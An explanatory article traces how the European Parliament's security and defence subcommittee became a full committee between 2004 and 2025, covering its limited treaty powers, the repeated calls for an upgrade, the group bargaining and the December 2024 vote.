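# How the European Parliament's defence subcommittee became a full committee, 2004–2025

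## The subcommittee of 2004 and the limits of its powers

The Committee on Security and Defence (SEDE) deals with the European Union's defence policy in the European Parliament. Its members follow the EU's military and civilian missions abroad, question the officials who run them and draft the Parliament's positions on defence. For its first twenty years, SEDE was a subcommittee of the Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET). *MEPs to form new committees on defence and health* (Science|Business, 2024) reported that the Parliament voted in December 2024 to make SEDE a full committee, with 43 members instead of 30. The change took effect in January 2025. How much it could achieve depends on whether SEDE had been limited by the Parliament's own rules or by the EU's treaties, which the Parliament cannot rewrite.

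### Committees and subcommittees

The Parliament is the EU's directly elected assembly. On most subjects, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the Parliament passes them jointly with the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Members of the Parliament do the detailed work in permanent bodies called standing committees. Annex VI of the Parliament's Rules of Procedure lists these committees and the subjects each one covers.

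When a proposal arrives, the Parliament's President refers it to the committee responsible. That committee names a rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's position, and votes on the draft before it goes to the full Parliament. The rapporteur also leads the Parliament's team in later talks with the Council, and the chair or a vice-chair of the same committee presides over the team (Mańko, 2024, *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure*).

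Other committees with a substantial interest can give an opinion, which on a draft law consists of amendments. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 57* (2025), the committee responsible must vote on these amendments but may reject them. The other committee can then usually put the rejected amendments to the full Parliament itself. Where a matter belongs to two or three committees and none has the stronger claim, they can share the lead under the joint committee procedure. Each names a rapporteur, and the members meet and vote as a single committee. A reform in force since July 2024 abolished a further arrangement, the associated committee procedure.

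A committee may also write an own-initiative report, which states a position but does not make law. The European Parliament's *Rule 55* (2025) requires the committee to first get permission from the Conference of Presidents, which consists of the Parliament's President and the leaders of its political groups.

A subcommittee meets, holds hearings and drafts texts much as a full committee does. But the European Parliament's *Rule 218* (2024) requires it to report to a parent committee and to take its full members from that committee. SEDE could therefore write a report but not adopt one. AFET amended the draft and voted on it before it went to the full Parliament.

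### A new body in July 2004

EU governments launched the European Security and Defence Policy at a summit in Cologne in June 1999, under pressure from the Kosovo crisis. The Treaty of Lisbon later renamed it the Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP). The first military mission, Concordia, went to what is now North Macedonia in 2003. By October 2007 the EU had undertaken 17 operations, four of them military, according to *Parliamentary Oversight of Civilian and Military ESDP Missions* (Born, Dowling and colleagues, 2007), a study that SEDE commissioned.

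At first AFET handled the new policy itself, along with much else. Diedrichs (2004), in *The Powers of the European Parliament*, counted 133 reports that AFET adopted between July 1999 and March 2004. Only about 30 per cent concerned the common foreign and security policy, which included defence. The coming enlargement of the Union took up much of the committee's time. Over roughly the same years AFET held eight hearings, mostly on human rights.

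Parliament set up SEDE at the start of the 2004–2009 parliamentary term. AFET's list of responsibilities still included both foreign and defence policy. EU Monitor's *Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET)* quotes a sentence added to that list, which says that in this context AFET "is assisted by a subcommittee on security and defence". SEDE received no list of powers of its own.

On 29 July 2004 Agence Europe (2004), a Brussels news agency, reported that the subcommittee had elected Karl von Wogau as its chair. Von Wogau, a German Christian Democrat, had sat in the Parliament since 1979 and had chaired its economic and monetary affairs committee for many years. The vice-chairs were Ana Maria Gomes of Portugal, Girts Valdis Kristovskis of Latvia and Michal Brejc of Slovenia. Latvia and Slovenia had joined the EU less than three months earlier, and the choice of vice-chairs fitted the subcommittee's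 membership. Von Wogau told journalists that September that many of his colleagues came from the new member states and that some of them were former heads of state or government.

SEDE's first chair was Karl von Wogau, followed by Arnaud Danjean (2009–2014), Anna Fotyga (2014–2019), Nathalie Loiseau (2019–2024) and, since July 2024, Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann. Some lists of chairs begin well before 2004 because they mistakenly combine SEDE with an earlier security subcommittee of the 1980s and 1990s. Agence Europe's *Karl von Wogau says broad debate needed on EU's security strategy* (2004) described the subcommittee as new, and Born and colleagues, working for SEDE three years later, dated its establishment to the 2004–2009 term.

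### What the treaty gives the Parliament

The member states' governments decide defence policy, nearly always unanimously, and the Treaty on European Union rules out legislation in the field. When SEDE began work, Article 21 of that treaty gave the Parliament the right to be consulted on the "main aspects and the basic choices" of foreign and security policy. The Parliament could ask the Council questions, make recommendations to it and hold a debate once a year. Diedrichs called these rights "soft" because the Council did not have to follow the Parliament's view.

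Article 36 has since replaced that text. The duty to inform and consult now falls on the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, who must also ensure that the Parliament's views are "duly taken into consideration". The article expressly names the CSDP and provides for two debates a year instead of one. It does not specify how often or in what form consultation must happen, or what due consideration requires. The Parliament still has no power of approval, and its rights under the article belong to it as a whole, so reorganising its committees could not extend them.

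For example, the Council adopted the legal act for EUFOR Althea, the EU's military mission in Bosnia, on 12 July 2004, the month in which SEDE elected its first chair. Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on the mission on 17 November, four months after the Council's decision and two weeks before the launch. For the 2006 mission to the Democratic Republic of Congo, Parliament adopted its resolution before the Council acted, but that resolution was not binding either.

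The Parliament has more control over the part of the policy funded by the EU budget, which it adopts jointly with the Council. That budget covers the running costs of civilian missions. Member states pay for military operations outside the EU budget, since 2021 through a fund called the European Peace Facility, and the Parliament has no say in that spending.

### What the Parliament's own rules withheld

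*The extent of the European Parliament's competence in Common Security and Defence* (Moser and Blockmans, 2022) gives the fullest account of how SEDE worked under these conditions. It combines a legal analysis of the treaties, case law and agreements between the institutions with seven interviews held in February and March 2022. Three interviewees worked in the Parliament (one each for SEDE, the research service and the Budget Committee), three in the EU's diplomatic service (the European External Action Service) and one in the Commission's legal service. Russia was invading Ukraine at the time, and nobody from the Council was available. SEDE also commissioned this study. It is good evidence of how insiders saw the subcommittee but offers rather little on how much governments heeded it.

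The interviewees thought well of SEDE as a place for discussion and learning. Between the start of the 2019 term and the spring of 2022, it organised or co-organised more than a dozen public hearings, commissioned some 15 studies and produced six own-initiative reports, on subjects such as cyber defence and cooperation with NATO. The interviewees particularly praised its oversight of missions. Heads of missions came to report, members asked them informed questions and visited personnel in the field, and mission staff sometimes contacted members on their own initiative to point out a problem.

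SEDE could not vote, because all votes took place in AFET, which had 75 members to SEDE's 30. SEDE did not vote on budgets either. Any part it had in a budget file was through informal channels, and one interviewee said this depended heavily on the goodwill of the Budget Committee's rapporteur. Born and colleagues observed in 2007 that SEDE's work plan followed AFET's priorities.

Staffing was a related complaint. In 2007 SEDE's secretariat had eight people, who spent much of their time organising meetings, and the subcommittee had 160,000 euros for outside research. By 2022 the Commission had gained a department for defence industry and space, and the diplomatic service was building up a directorate for security and defence. The interviewee from the Parliament's research service said that SEDE's administrative staff had not grown.

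SEDE's limited access to secret documents is harder to attribute to its rank as a subcommittee. Under a 2002 agreement between the Parliament and the Council, only five members, the chair of AFET and four others, may read sensitive defence documents. The agreement does not give them access to the lowest class of secret papers, which makes up most of the classified documents in the Council's register, or to the internal working papers that account for roughly a third of all Council documents. Interviewees partly blamed the Parliament itself, citing leaks, staff without security clearance and the lack of a protected space for the most sensitive material. Because it lacked such a space, even senior members did not see the threat analysis behind the Strategic Compass, the EU's 2022 defence strategy. Making SEDE a full committee would not by itself have given more members access or prevented leaks.

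The criticism most relevant to SEDE's status is that the Parliament had scattered its defence work across committees. The Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) led on laws about the defence industry, the Budget Committee led on money, and international agreements with a defence element went to committees that, according to two interviewees, often lacked the expertise to examine them. Each committee had its own priorities, and information that reached one did not necessarily reach the others. But the same interviewees saw the Parliament as divided by political group and nationality too, and reorganising the committees would not remove those divisions.

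The subcommittee was weak partly because its members did not use the powers they had. Any member may put written questions to the Council, whatever the rank of their committee. Born and colleagues found only a handful of questions on the four missions they examined. Fifteen years later, some of Moser and Blockmans's interviewees were a little astonished that members who pressed officials hard in closed meetings so seldom followed up in writing.

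### The European Defence Fund

The law that set up the European Defence Fund is the best case for distinguishing the limits set by the treaty from the Parliament's own. The fund pays for defence research and equipment development out of the EU budget. Its legal basis is the treaty articles on industry and research, which give the Parliament full power to make law with the Council, so Article 36 was no obstacle. The Parliament could amend the text, hold out in negotiations and, as a last resort, reject it.

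The file went to ITRE, and AFET, the Budget Committee and the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection gave opinions. The Parliament sought, among other changes, a requirement that projects comply with the values and norms of national, EU and international law. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council then agreed a text, which ITRE endorsed. The full Parliament adopted its first-reading position on 18 April 2019 and its final resolution on 29 April 2021.

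SEDE, the body with the defence specialists, had no formal role at any of these stages. ITRE led the work, and AFET gave the foreign affairs opinion. According to two interviewees, one from SEDE and one from the Budget Committee, SEDE was left with personal contact with ITRE's rapporteur. Such contact can work well, but it gives no right to vote, to join the negotiations or even to receive an answer. The interviewees also thought the Parliament had not debated the details of the fund in enough depth. Moser and Blockmans credit SEDE with contributing to both of the Parliament's legislative resolutions on the fund, but they give no example of a provision it supplied.

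The exclusion mattered more because it came while the regulation was being drafted, which was the Parliament's real opportunity to shape the fund. At that stage, SEDE had to rely on a colleague's willingness to listen. Once the regulation was in force, the Commission took over the work programme and the award of grants, through a type of decision in which the Parliament has no part. The Parliament receives reports and can comment on them.

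The Parliament created this part of the problem itself, since it assigns files under its own rules. One interviewee suggested that an agreement in the Conference of Presidents would be enough to put SEDE in charge of budgetary matters, if a political majority wanted it. Others wanted to go further and make SEDE a full committee.

### Influence without a vote

SEDE had some influence despite these limits. Moser and Blockmans report that the Parliament went beyond its formal powers on several files. Their most striking example is permanent structured cooperation (PESCO), a framework in which groups of member states commit to developing military capabilities together. The Council set it up in December 2017, and the Parliament had no formal role in the decision. SEDE reportedly still coordinated with the diplomatic service and adopted a report that shaped the outcome.

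SEDE may well have helped to prepare for PESCO in 2017, but the evidence is slim. The claim rests on a single interviewee, an official of the diplomatic service, and Moser and Blockmans write that the report "allegedly" had this effect. They do not identify the report. The one PESCO text in their list of SEDE's work is a recommendation of October 2020, nearly three years after the founding decision. Three other interviewees said that the diplomatic service shared no information on PESCO with the Parliament, formally or informally, and referred members to the national governments instead.

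SEDE had a more concrete route to influence in the negotiations over Britain's departure from the EU. As its chair, Loiseau sat in the Parliament's Brexit coordination group with the chairs of AFET and ITRE, and so had access to Michel Barnier, the EU's chief negotiator. The interviewee from SEDE said that this allowed the subcommittee to influence the political declaration that accompanied the withdrawal agreement. The interviewee is hardly a neutral source, but the claim is plausible because Loiseau's seat in the group gave SEDE a part in the discussions, which it had lacked on the defence fund.

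SEDE could also help set the agenda. Each year it drafted the Parliament's report on the CSDP, which responded to the official account of the year. Loiseau's report, which the Parliament adopted in February 2022, repeated the call for a permanent military headquarters for EU operations. The diplomatic service told Moser and Blockmans that it searched these reports for proposals it might take up, although there was no formal procedure for following them up.

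Much of the rest depended on personal contacts. Several interviewees valued the informal meetings of the Kangaroo Group, where MEPs, outside experts and industry representatives discussed defence off the record. The organisers decided who could attend. Three interviewees pointed to the French politicians then in key posts, with Loiseau at SEDE and Thierry Breton in charge of defence industry at the Commission. Moser and Blockmans saw a risk in relying on such contacts, because if relations with the diplomatic service cooled, the Parliament could lose information that it had no formal means of getting back.

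## The case for a full committee

Supporters of an upgrade wanted SEDE to have the right to vote on defence laws, take part in talks with the Council and influence defence funding. It had until then sought these powers through personal contacts. They argued that an upgrade would improve accountability, bring scattered files together and give the Commission's growing defence staff a counterpart in the Parliament. The Parliament endorsed the idea several times between 2016 and 2024 but did not act on it.

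### Calls for an upgrade, 2015–2024

The demand for more oversight goes back to SEDE's first chair, von Wogau, who argued in *Neue Entwicklungen in der europäischen Außen- und Sicherheitspolitik* that citizens would trust a European defence policy only if parliamentary oversight grew and decisions became more transparent. His argument supports stronger scrutiny, but not necessarily a new committee.

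In February 2015, a task force of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, explicitly proposed a full committee. Javier Solana, the EU's former foreign policy chief, chaired the group, and Arnaud Danjean, who had led SEDE until the previous year, was a member. The group's report, *More Union in European Defence* (Blockmans and Faleg, 2015), recommended the change to improve the "transparency and accountability" of decisions in a future European Defence Union, which would also have a council of defence ministers and a permanent military headquarters. The recommendations reflected a general consensus, but not every member agreed with all of them, so Danjean's membership does not prove that he wanted the upgrade.

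The Parliament took up the idea the following year. *Report on the European Defence Union* (Paet, 2016), drafted for AFET by the Estonian Liberal Urmas Paet, called for a full committee to monitor PESCO, which governments had yet to launch. The full Parliament adopted the report on 22 November 2016 by 359 votes to 255, with 70 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, *European defence union*. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on European Council to invest in creation of Defence* put the votes in favour at 369.

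On 16 March 2017 the Parliament adopted a resolution on the possibilities that the Lisbon Treaty offered for defence, by 360 votes to 212 with 48 abstentions. In it, the Parliament urged itself to make SEDE a full committee. The roll call on Parltrack, a website that collects the Parliament's records, shows heavy support from the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group. The Socialists were less united, with 17 of their German members voting in favour and five against. Eleven German Greens and 16 Polish Conservatives voted against, as did most nationalists. The roll call is poor evidence of how many members objected to a new committee, because they were voting on the whole text, which also called for defence spending of 2 per cent of GDP and a permanent multinational force.

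AFET repeated the demand that autumn in its annual report on defence policy, but it is less certain that the full Parliament did. The European Parliament's summary of AFET's version includes the call, but its summary of the text adopted on 13 December 2017, *Annual report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy*, does not. Parliament adopted the text by 368 votes to 237, with 61 abstentions, according to its press release *MEPs advocate stronger EU foreign and defence policy*.

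The majorities were larger after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The annual report for 2022, by the Belgian Christian Democrat Tom Vandenkendelaere, passed on 18 January 2023 by 459 votes to 93, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2023) records that the report again called for a full committee. The next report, by the Estonian Socialist Sven Mikser, passed on 28 February 2024 by 350 votes to 91, with 96 abstentions. Support rose from just over half of the members voting in November 2016 to 72 per cent in January 2023, then slipped to 65 per cent in February 2024. These too were votes on long texts, which by then dealt mainly with the war.

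### Accountability

The European Parliament's February 2024 resolution, *Implementation of the common security and defence policy*, contains the fullest version of the accountability argument. Members pointed to rising defence spending at EU level and in the member states, and concluded that defence was becoming "a genuine EU policy field requiring full parliamentary scrutiny and accountability". In 2023 alone, the Parliament and the Council had passed one defence law, known as EDIRPA, to encourage governments to buy arms together and another to support ammunition production.

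Csernatoni and Lațici (2020), in *Empowering the European Parliament*, had made much the same argument before the war. They wrote that the Parliament's capacity to scrutinise defence should grow in proportion to the EU's responsibility for it. They also noted that most national parliaments had a full defence committee. Lațici worked for the Parliament's research service at the time, though both wrote in a personal capacity.

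The Parliament already voted on these laws, in ITRE and then in plenary, so the argument depends on the premise that defence specialists would scrutinise them better than the committees in charge. This premise has some support, as Moser and Blockmans report that insiders complained the Parliament had not debated the European Defence Fund in enough detail. But Csernatoni and Lațici credit the Parliament with securing a ban on using the fund for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, even though SEDE had no formal role in the file.

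SEDE had also contributed to EU defence research without a vote of its own. According to Csernatoni and Lațici, the Parliament, working through the subcommittee, put a pilot project on defence research into the EU budgets for 2015 and 2016. The project prepared the way for a larger research programme, but SEDE still needed other bodies to approve the money.

Supporters did not always distinguish scrutiny of EU laws from control over governments. Two amendments that AFET members proposed to the 2017 annual report, both preserved by Parltrack, show the difference. One called for a full committee so that SEDE could scrutinise legal acts on security and defence, which the Parliament could largely arrange itself. The other linked the upgrade to greater powers over the CSDP and more democratic decisions on it, which would have required governments to give up some control.

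The Parliament also had no control over much of the growth in spending. By February 2024 the EU had supplied Ukraine with more than 5 billion euros' worth of military equipment through the European Peace Facility. National defence budgets were a matter for national parliaments. For defence programmes funded by the EU budget, the February 2024 resolution separately demanded that the Commission adopt their work programmes as delegated acts, which the Parliament can block. Making SEDE a full committee would not have given the Parliament that power.

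### One committee for defence files

One argument for a full committee was that it would bring coherence to the scattered defence work that Moser and Blockmans had described. In February 2024 the Parliament asked for a committee with "full legislative and budgetary responsibilities on European defence matters", including measures to strengthen the defence industry, on the condition that it take the lead on the EU's emerging defence law.

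The argument for a full committee depends on other committees giving up files. If ITRE kept the defence industry and the Budget Committee kept defence funding, upgrading SEDE would add another voting committee to a field that already had several. SEDE would gain a formal voice, which is worth something, but defence work would be just as scattered.

The subjects that supporters wanted a full committee to cover suggest how difficult the transfer would be. Rasa Juknevičienė, a Lithuanian EPP member who had been a vice-chair of SEDE since 2019, gave Euronews a list in July 2024 that ran from military mobility and the defence industry to cyber defence, foreign interference and cooperation with NATO (Soler, *European Parliament subcommittee on security and defence unlikely to be promoted*). Military mobility, the movement of troops and equipment across borders, depends on roads, bridges and railways,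 so the transport committee has an interest in it. ITRE had an established claim to the defence industry. A defence committee could lead on some of these files, but it would have to share others.

Supporters also cited the law on joint arms purchases. In February 2024 the Parliament praised the cooperation between SEDE and ITRE on it and gave this as a reason to involve SEDE in future laws. The cooperation is a fair example of what SEDE's specialists could contribute, but it also supports the case against a full committee, since SEDE and ITRE worked together successfully while SEDE was still a subcommittee.

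### A counterpart to the Commission

From the start, the case for a full committee included the idea that Parliament's structure should match the executive's. The 2015 task force called for both a full committee and a new council of defence ministers, as did the resolutions of November 2016 and March 2017. After the Commission created its department for defence industry and space, the argument shifted towards the need for a parliamentary body to oversee it.

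In February 2024 the Parliament asked for a commissioner for the Defence Union. According to the Parliament's summary of the resolution, the commissioner and the new committee would together oversee a dedicated defence budget. Members voted separately on the commissioner, and Agence Europe's *MEPs support creation of a Commissioner dedicated to defence* reported 371 votes in favour and 171 against. Support came mainly from the EPP, the Socialists, the Greens and the liberal group Renew Europe.

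By the summer the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had proposed a defence commissioner, and supporters of the upgrade used the proposal to argue their case. Juknevičienė told Euronews that if there was to be a defence commissioner, "the parliamentary dimension must also be present". The Spanish Socialist Javi López thought a full committee would provide a direct line to the commissioner and firmer institutional oversight, and make the strategic importance of defence more visible. Renew Europe also supported the upgrade, as a way to strengthen cooperation with NATO and match the EU's ambitions for its military capabilities.

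López did not speak for his group. The Socialists said in a statement that the existing committee structure was "fit for purpose" and that recent changes to the Parliament's rules would make it more efficient. They had not ruled out an upgrade but attached conditions that had not yet been met. The group was less supportive than one might expect, given that one of its members had drafted the February resolution.

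Matching the executive makes sense only if the commissioner is in charge of defence broadly. Thierry Breton, then responsible for the defence industry at the Commission, doubted that this was possible. He told journalists in February 2024 that a true defence commissioner would require a change to the treaties, and that he was already the EU's commissioner for the defence industry. Breton was defending his own portfolio, but his point is a good one. The obvious counterpart to a commissioner for the defence industry was ITRE. SEDE could fill that role only if it first took over the industrial files, so this argument depended on the same transfer of work as the argument from coherence.

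### Why the resolutions changed nothing

All these calls appeared in own-initiative reports, which are not binding, even on the Parliament. To make SEDE a full committee, the Conference of Presidents had to propose a change to the list of committees, and the full Parliament had to vote for it. AFET could draft resolutions calling for the change, but it could not start that procedure.

It was also much easier to support an upgrade in a resolution than to carry one out. Voting for the annual report took no files from ITRE and no responsibilities from AFET. A proposal from the group leaders would have to do one or both, and the leaders would have to agree on the details. This is probably why majorities voted for the resolutions but Parliament did not act on them for years. In July 2024 several sources told Euronews that there was still no majority for changing the committees' responsibilities.

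In January 2023 the Parliament had proposed a weaker remedy, which was to include SEDE as a "co-deciding committee" on every law with substantial implications for security and defence. It cited the rule on the joint committee procedure, under which SEDE would have shared files like the European Defence Fund with ITRE.

The proposal fit poorly with the rest of the rules, which reserve the joint procedure for full committees. Without a rule change, AFET would presumably have been the joint leader in name, with SEDE's members doing some of the work. The February 2024 version was vaguer. The Parliament said that SEDE should be "included in all legislative procedures with relevant implications for European defence" until a full committee existed, but did not specify whether this meant a vote, a seat in the negotiations or only a chance to comment.

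### Does defence integration strengthen the Parliament?

Supporters of a full committee expected the Parliament to become more powerful as the EU did more in defence. Csernatoni and Lațici thought this could happen, and saw the Parliament's role in the law on the European Defence Fund as an opportunity. They imagined a Parliament in 2025 in which SEDE was a full committee and other institutions asked for its views. SEDE did become a full committee that year. But they had called the picture "perhaps overly optimistic", and warned that the Parliament could be said to exercise its power successfully only if the effects on defence policy were tangible.

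IRSEM, the French defence ministry's strategic research institute, was more sceptical. It found that the Parliament had only political influence over the CSDP, although it could use its budget powers and its right of access to Council documents. The institute suggested that closer cooperation between parliaments might compensate for the policy's lack of democratic legitimacy. Such cooperation would involve the national parliaments that can hold defence ministers to account, not just the European Parliament's committees.

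PESCO, which the Council set up without the Parliament, is the clearest evidence that integration need not help the Parliament. As Csernatoni and Lațici pointed out in 2020, the participating states also paid for it. The Parliament had anticipated this problem. In its March 2017 resolution calling for a full committee, it also asked for PESCO to have its own section in the EU budget, which would have given MEPs a vote on the money.

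The 2015 task force did not resolve the problem either. Blockmans and Faleg wanted to build the Defence Union's military budget on Athena, a mechanism outside the EU budget through which governments then shared some of the costs of EU military operations. The full committee they proposed could have questioned officials about that spending but not voted on it.

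## The objections and the decision of December 2024

Opponents of the upgrade could also question why the Parliament needed another full committee when governments would still decide where to send troops and which weapons to buy. Some members opposed any EU role in defence, and the committees that already handled defence files wanted to keep them. The upgrade looked unlikely in July 2024, but it passed in December after the main pro-European groups combined it with proposals for other committees they wanted. The version that passed took very little away from the committees already handling defence files.

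### The Conservative objection

In July 2024, Witold Waszczykowski, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), told Soler that his group supported higher defence spending, joint procurement and armed forces that could operate together, but that a subcommittee could deal with all of this. He said that a full committee would add "another layer of EU bureaucracy" to defence planning, and that decisions on deployments and procurement had to stay with the member states.

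Waszczykowski described the law on deployments correctly, and SEDE's chair, the German liberal Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, agreed with him. She wanted more powers for SEDE but called defence policy "a core competence of the member states" in EUobserver's *SEDE* (2024). The member states' control of defence is a good reason to expect little from an upgrade but a weaker reason to oppose one, since a full committee would not decide on deployments either.

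His point about procurement is less convincing. The EU had already passed a law on joint arms purchases, and the Commission had proposed a larger European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), worth 1.5 billion euros. The Parliament would vote on EDIP whether or not SEDE became a full committee, so the upgrade affected only which committee prepared the vote. Waszczykowski himself accepted that a full committee might help with joint procurement.

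The upgrade would remove a stage for SEDE's own reports, because AFET would no longer vote on them. But it would add bureaucracy to defence laws if AFET and ITRE kept their claims to them, because there would be one more committee to satisfy.

### Opposition to an EU role in defence

The Left rejected a full committee. In November 2024 Marc Botenga, the Belgian who coordinated the group's work in SEDE, tabled an amendment to AFET's annual defence report, in which he argued that the EU's defence industry programmes "violate Article 41.2 TEU" and need to be classified as illegal (Parltrack, *12 Amendments of Marc BOTENGA related to 2024/2082(INI)*). Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union bars the EU budget from paying for operations with military or defence implications. In the same amendment, Botenga also opposed further militarisation of the EU.

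Botenga's amendment did not mention the committee, but his argument applies to it. If the programmes are illegal, a committee that specialises in passing them makes matters worse, however well it scrutinises them. The counter-argument is that the programmes rest on the treaty's articles on industry and research, and that paying a company to develop a weapon is not a military operation. This is a reasonable reading of the treaty, but it becomes a little harder to defend when supporters present the same programmes as steps towards a Defence Union.

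Italy's Five Star Movement, whose members sit with The Left, objected on political grounds. After the vote, its delegation said that the committee "was born with the clear intention of continuing the military escalation", as Bortoletto (2024) reported in *Two new committees and two intergroups are born in the European Parliament*. The delegation cited a proposal for joint EU borrowing to buy arms for countries at war, which it considered contrary to the EU's 2008 rules on arms exports. It also complained that the Parliament had created a defence committee but refused to create a peace intergroup, an informal cross-party forum. Marco Tarquinio, an Italian who sat with the Socialists and had backed the intergroup, said it was refused because an intergroup needed the support of three political groups and only The Left had sponsored this one.

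It is harder to establish why Patriots for Europe, a right-wing group founded in the summer of 2024, opposed the upgrade. Its best-documented complaint was about posts. With 86 members, it was the third-largest group, but the larger pro-European parties shut it out of every committee chair and vice-chair, according to Euronews (2025). Brussels Signal's *Press conference Patriot Alliance* (2024) recounts the group's complaint that the majority had ignored the rule on fair representation of political views. The Patriots had little to gain from a new committee run by the same parties, but we cannot infer their views on defence from this.

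Europe of Sovereign Nations, a smaller group further to the right, left a clearer record. Alexander Sell, a German member of the group, proposed amendments to the same annual report, listed in Parltrack's *12 Amendments of Alexander SELL related to 2024/2082(INI)*. He wanted defence policies "respecting the sovereignty of nations" and an EU that stayed out of conflicts that did not directly affect its territory. Many Patriots may have agreed, but Sell did not speak for their group.

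### The Socialists and the rival committees

The Socialists called the existing structure "fit for purpose" in July, and it made sense to try the Parliament's new rules before creating more committees. But those rules did little for SEDE while it remained a subcommittee.

The group did not tell Euronews what its conditions for an upgrade were. The most likely condition was a committee on housing. Mangin (2024), in *EU political groups agree on new, full-standing health committee*, reported that the groups had reached a broad deal in July covering health, defence and a housing committee "as called for by the S&D group" (the Socialists). On 3 October the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba announced an agreement on the same three subjects and, according to Agence Europe's *Agreement between political groups to set up special committees*, promised that the housing committee would have strong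 powers.

The Socialists' leader, Iratxe García, later endorsed both SEDE's upgrade and the housing committee. She cited the geopolitical climate, according to *European Parliament set for overhaul as four new committees are established*, an article by Planas and Patterson for the consultancy Grayling. Donald Trump's election in November may have strengthened her support, but it cannot explain an agreement announced a month earlier. The evidence for a trade is therefore fairly good, though circumstantial.

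AFET and ITRE objected to losing work. ITRE had led on the European Defence Fund, and a law like EDIP deals largely with companies, subsidies and supply chains, which ITRE's members knew better than SEDE's. AFET could point to the treaty, which makes defence policy part of foreign policy. If separate committees handled foreign policy and defence, the Parliament might take inconsistent positions on the same conflict. These are serious arguments, but members of both committees also had an interest in keeping influential files.

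Strack-Zimmermann had discussed taking over some procurement work from ITRE and some military mobility work from the transport committee, according to Science|Business. In January 2025 neither ITRE nor AFET wanted to give up EDIP, and Table.Media's *EU Parliament* (2025) reported that there had been differences over SEDE's powers "from the outset".

### From July to December 2024

On 17 July 2024 the Parliament set the size of its committees for the new term. The European Parliament's *Numerical strength of standing committees* (2024) lists SEDE as a subcommittee with 30 members, compared with 79 for AFET and 90 for ITRE. This is consistent with Soler's report that there was no majority for change, but seems to conflict with Mangin's account of a broad deal the same month. The groups may have reached the deal after Soler's article appeared, or they may have agreed to reorganise the committees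 later in the term.

At the end of October, Table.Media's *SEDE* (2024) reported that the upgrade, planned for the autumn, would be delayed until 1 January. The official reason was that the Parliament wanted to concentrate on the hearings of the incoming commissioners, but there was also a dispute over the new committee's powers.

By early December the EPP, the Socialists and Renew Europe were close to an agreement. Bion, in *Progress in European Parliament negotiations on committee reform*, described a package of four committees. SEDE and the subcommittee on public health would become standing committees. Parliament would also set up two temporary special committees, one on housing and one on the "Democracy Shield", the Commission's plan to counter foreign interference in elections and public debate.

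Each of the three groups stood to gain from the package. The EPP had pushed for the health committee, Renew had asked for the Democracy Shield committee, and the Socialists wanted the housing committee. The EPP and Renew also wanted SEDE upgraded. The package did not include a proposal from the summer to upgrade the human rights subcommittee, which remained a subcommittee.

The Conference of Presidents approved the package by written procedure on Friday 13 December, according to Agence Europe's *Conference of presidents of political groups validates reform of parliamentary committees* (2024). It was the second attempt, as Table.Media's *EU Parliament* (2024) noted. Even then, there were tensions with other committees over the subjects SEDE claimed, Soler and Iraola reported in *EU Parliament political groups strike deal on four new committees*.

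### The vote of 18 December

The full Parliament adopted the decision the following Wednesday by 448 votes to 161, with 40 abstentions. The table compares the groups' positions in July, as Soler reported them, with the roll call in HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendment of Annex VI*.

| Group | Position in July 2024 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | In favour | 166 | 0 | 0 |
| Socialists (S&D) | Content with existing structure; open to an upgrade on conditions | 119 | 2 | 3 |
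| Renew Europe | In favour | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | No comment | 44 | 0 | 4 |
| ECR | Saw no significant advantage | 40 | 12 | 19 |
| Patriots for Europe | None reported | 0 | 68 | 8 |
| The Left | Against | 1 | 38 | 3 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | None reported | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Non-attached members | None reported | 4 | 19 | 3 |

The three groups behind the package supplied 359 votes. Only 290 other members voted, so the decision would have passed even if all of them had opposed it.

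The Conservatives moved furthest from their July position, but they did not all vote the same way. Seventeen Polish members abstained, more than from any other country. Every EPP member who voted was in favour, so most of the 17 were probably from Waszczykowski's party, Law and Justice, which held Poland's ECR seats. French members voted 42 against and 36 in favour, which reflects the strength of the Patriots and The Left in France.

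These figures do not measure support for a defence committee alone, because the same text also created the health committee. A member who wanted one and disliked the other had to decide which mattered more. Some members feared that a health committee separate from the environment committee would make it harder to deal with problems that involve both areas. The German Socialist Tiemo Wölken welcomed the health committee but told Euronews (2024) that the EPP might use it to serve the pharmaceutical or tobacco lobby.

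A separate roll call that day gives some indication of how members weighed the two. Members voted by 440 to 180, with 32 abstentions, to keep a clause that made the health committee responsible for relations with the World Health Organization. HowTheyVote.eu records 67 Conservatives against the clause and only four in favour, yet 40 Conservatives then voted for the whole text. They evidently wanted something else in the text enough to accept the clause. This was plausibly the defence committee, since the group supports higher defence spending, but some may have liked the rest of the health committee's remit.

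In The Left, 15 members voted for the clause, one voted against and 26 abstained, but 38 then voted against the whole text. This fits the group's stated hostility to a defence committee, though a vote on one clause is weak evidence of its view of the health committee as a whole. The Patriots opposed both the clause and the final text, so their votes are less informative.

The Conservatives did not support everything in the package. Partei des Fortschritts' *Setting up a Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield* (2024) records that one ECR member voted for that committee, 43 voted against and 27 abstained. The Parliament approved it by 441 votes to 178, with 34 abstentions. So the 40 Conservatives who backed the defence and health committees were probably not just going along with the group leaders' deal.

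### What SEDE gained

The European Parliament's *Amendment of Annex VI* (2024) abolished the subcommittee with effect from the first day of the January session. The new committee had 43 members, still less than half as many as ITRE, but it now had its own entry in Annex VI, with 15 responsibilities.

SEDE is mainly responsible for the "promotion, implementation and monitoring" of the CSDP. It oversees the European Defence Agency, PESCO, the EU Military Staff and the European Security and Defence College. It is also responsible for the equipment and personnel for missions, the defence capabilities of the EU and its member states, and cyber-defence. It deals with relations with NATO and with international agreements on arms exports, disarmament and non-proliferation, if they are specific to defence.

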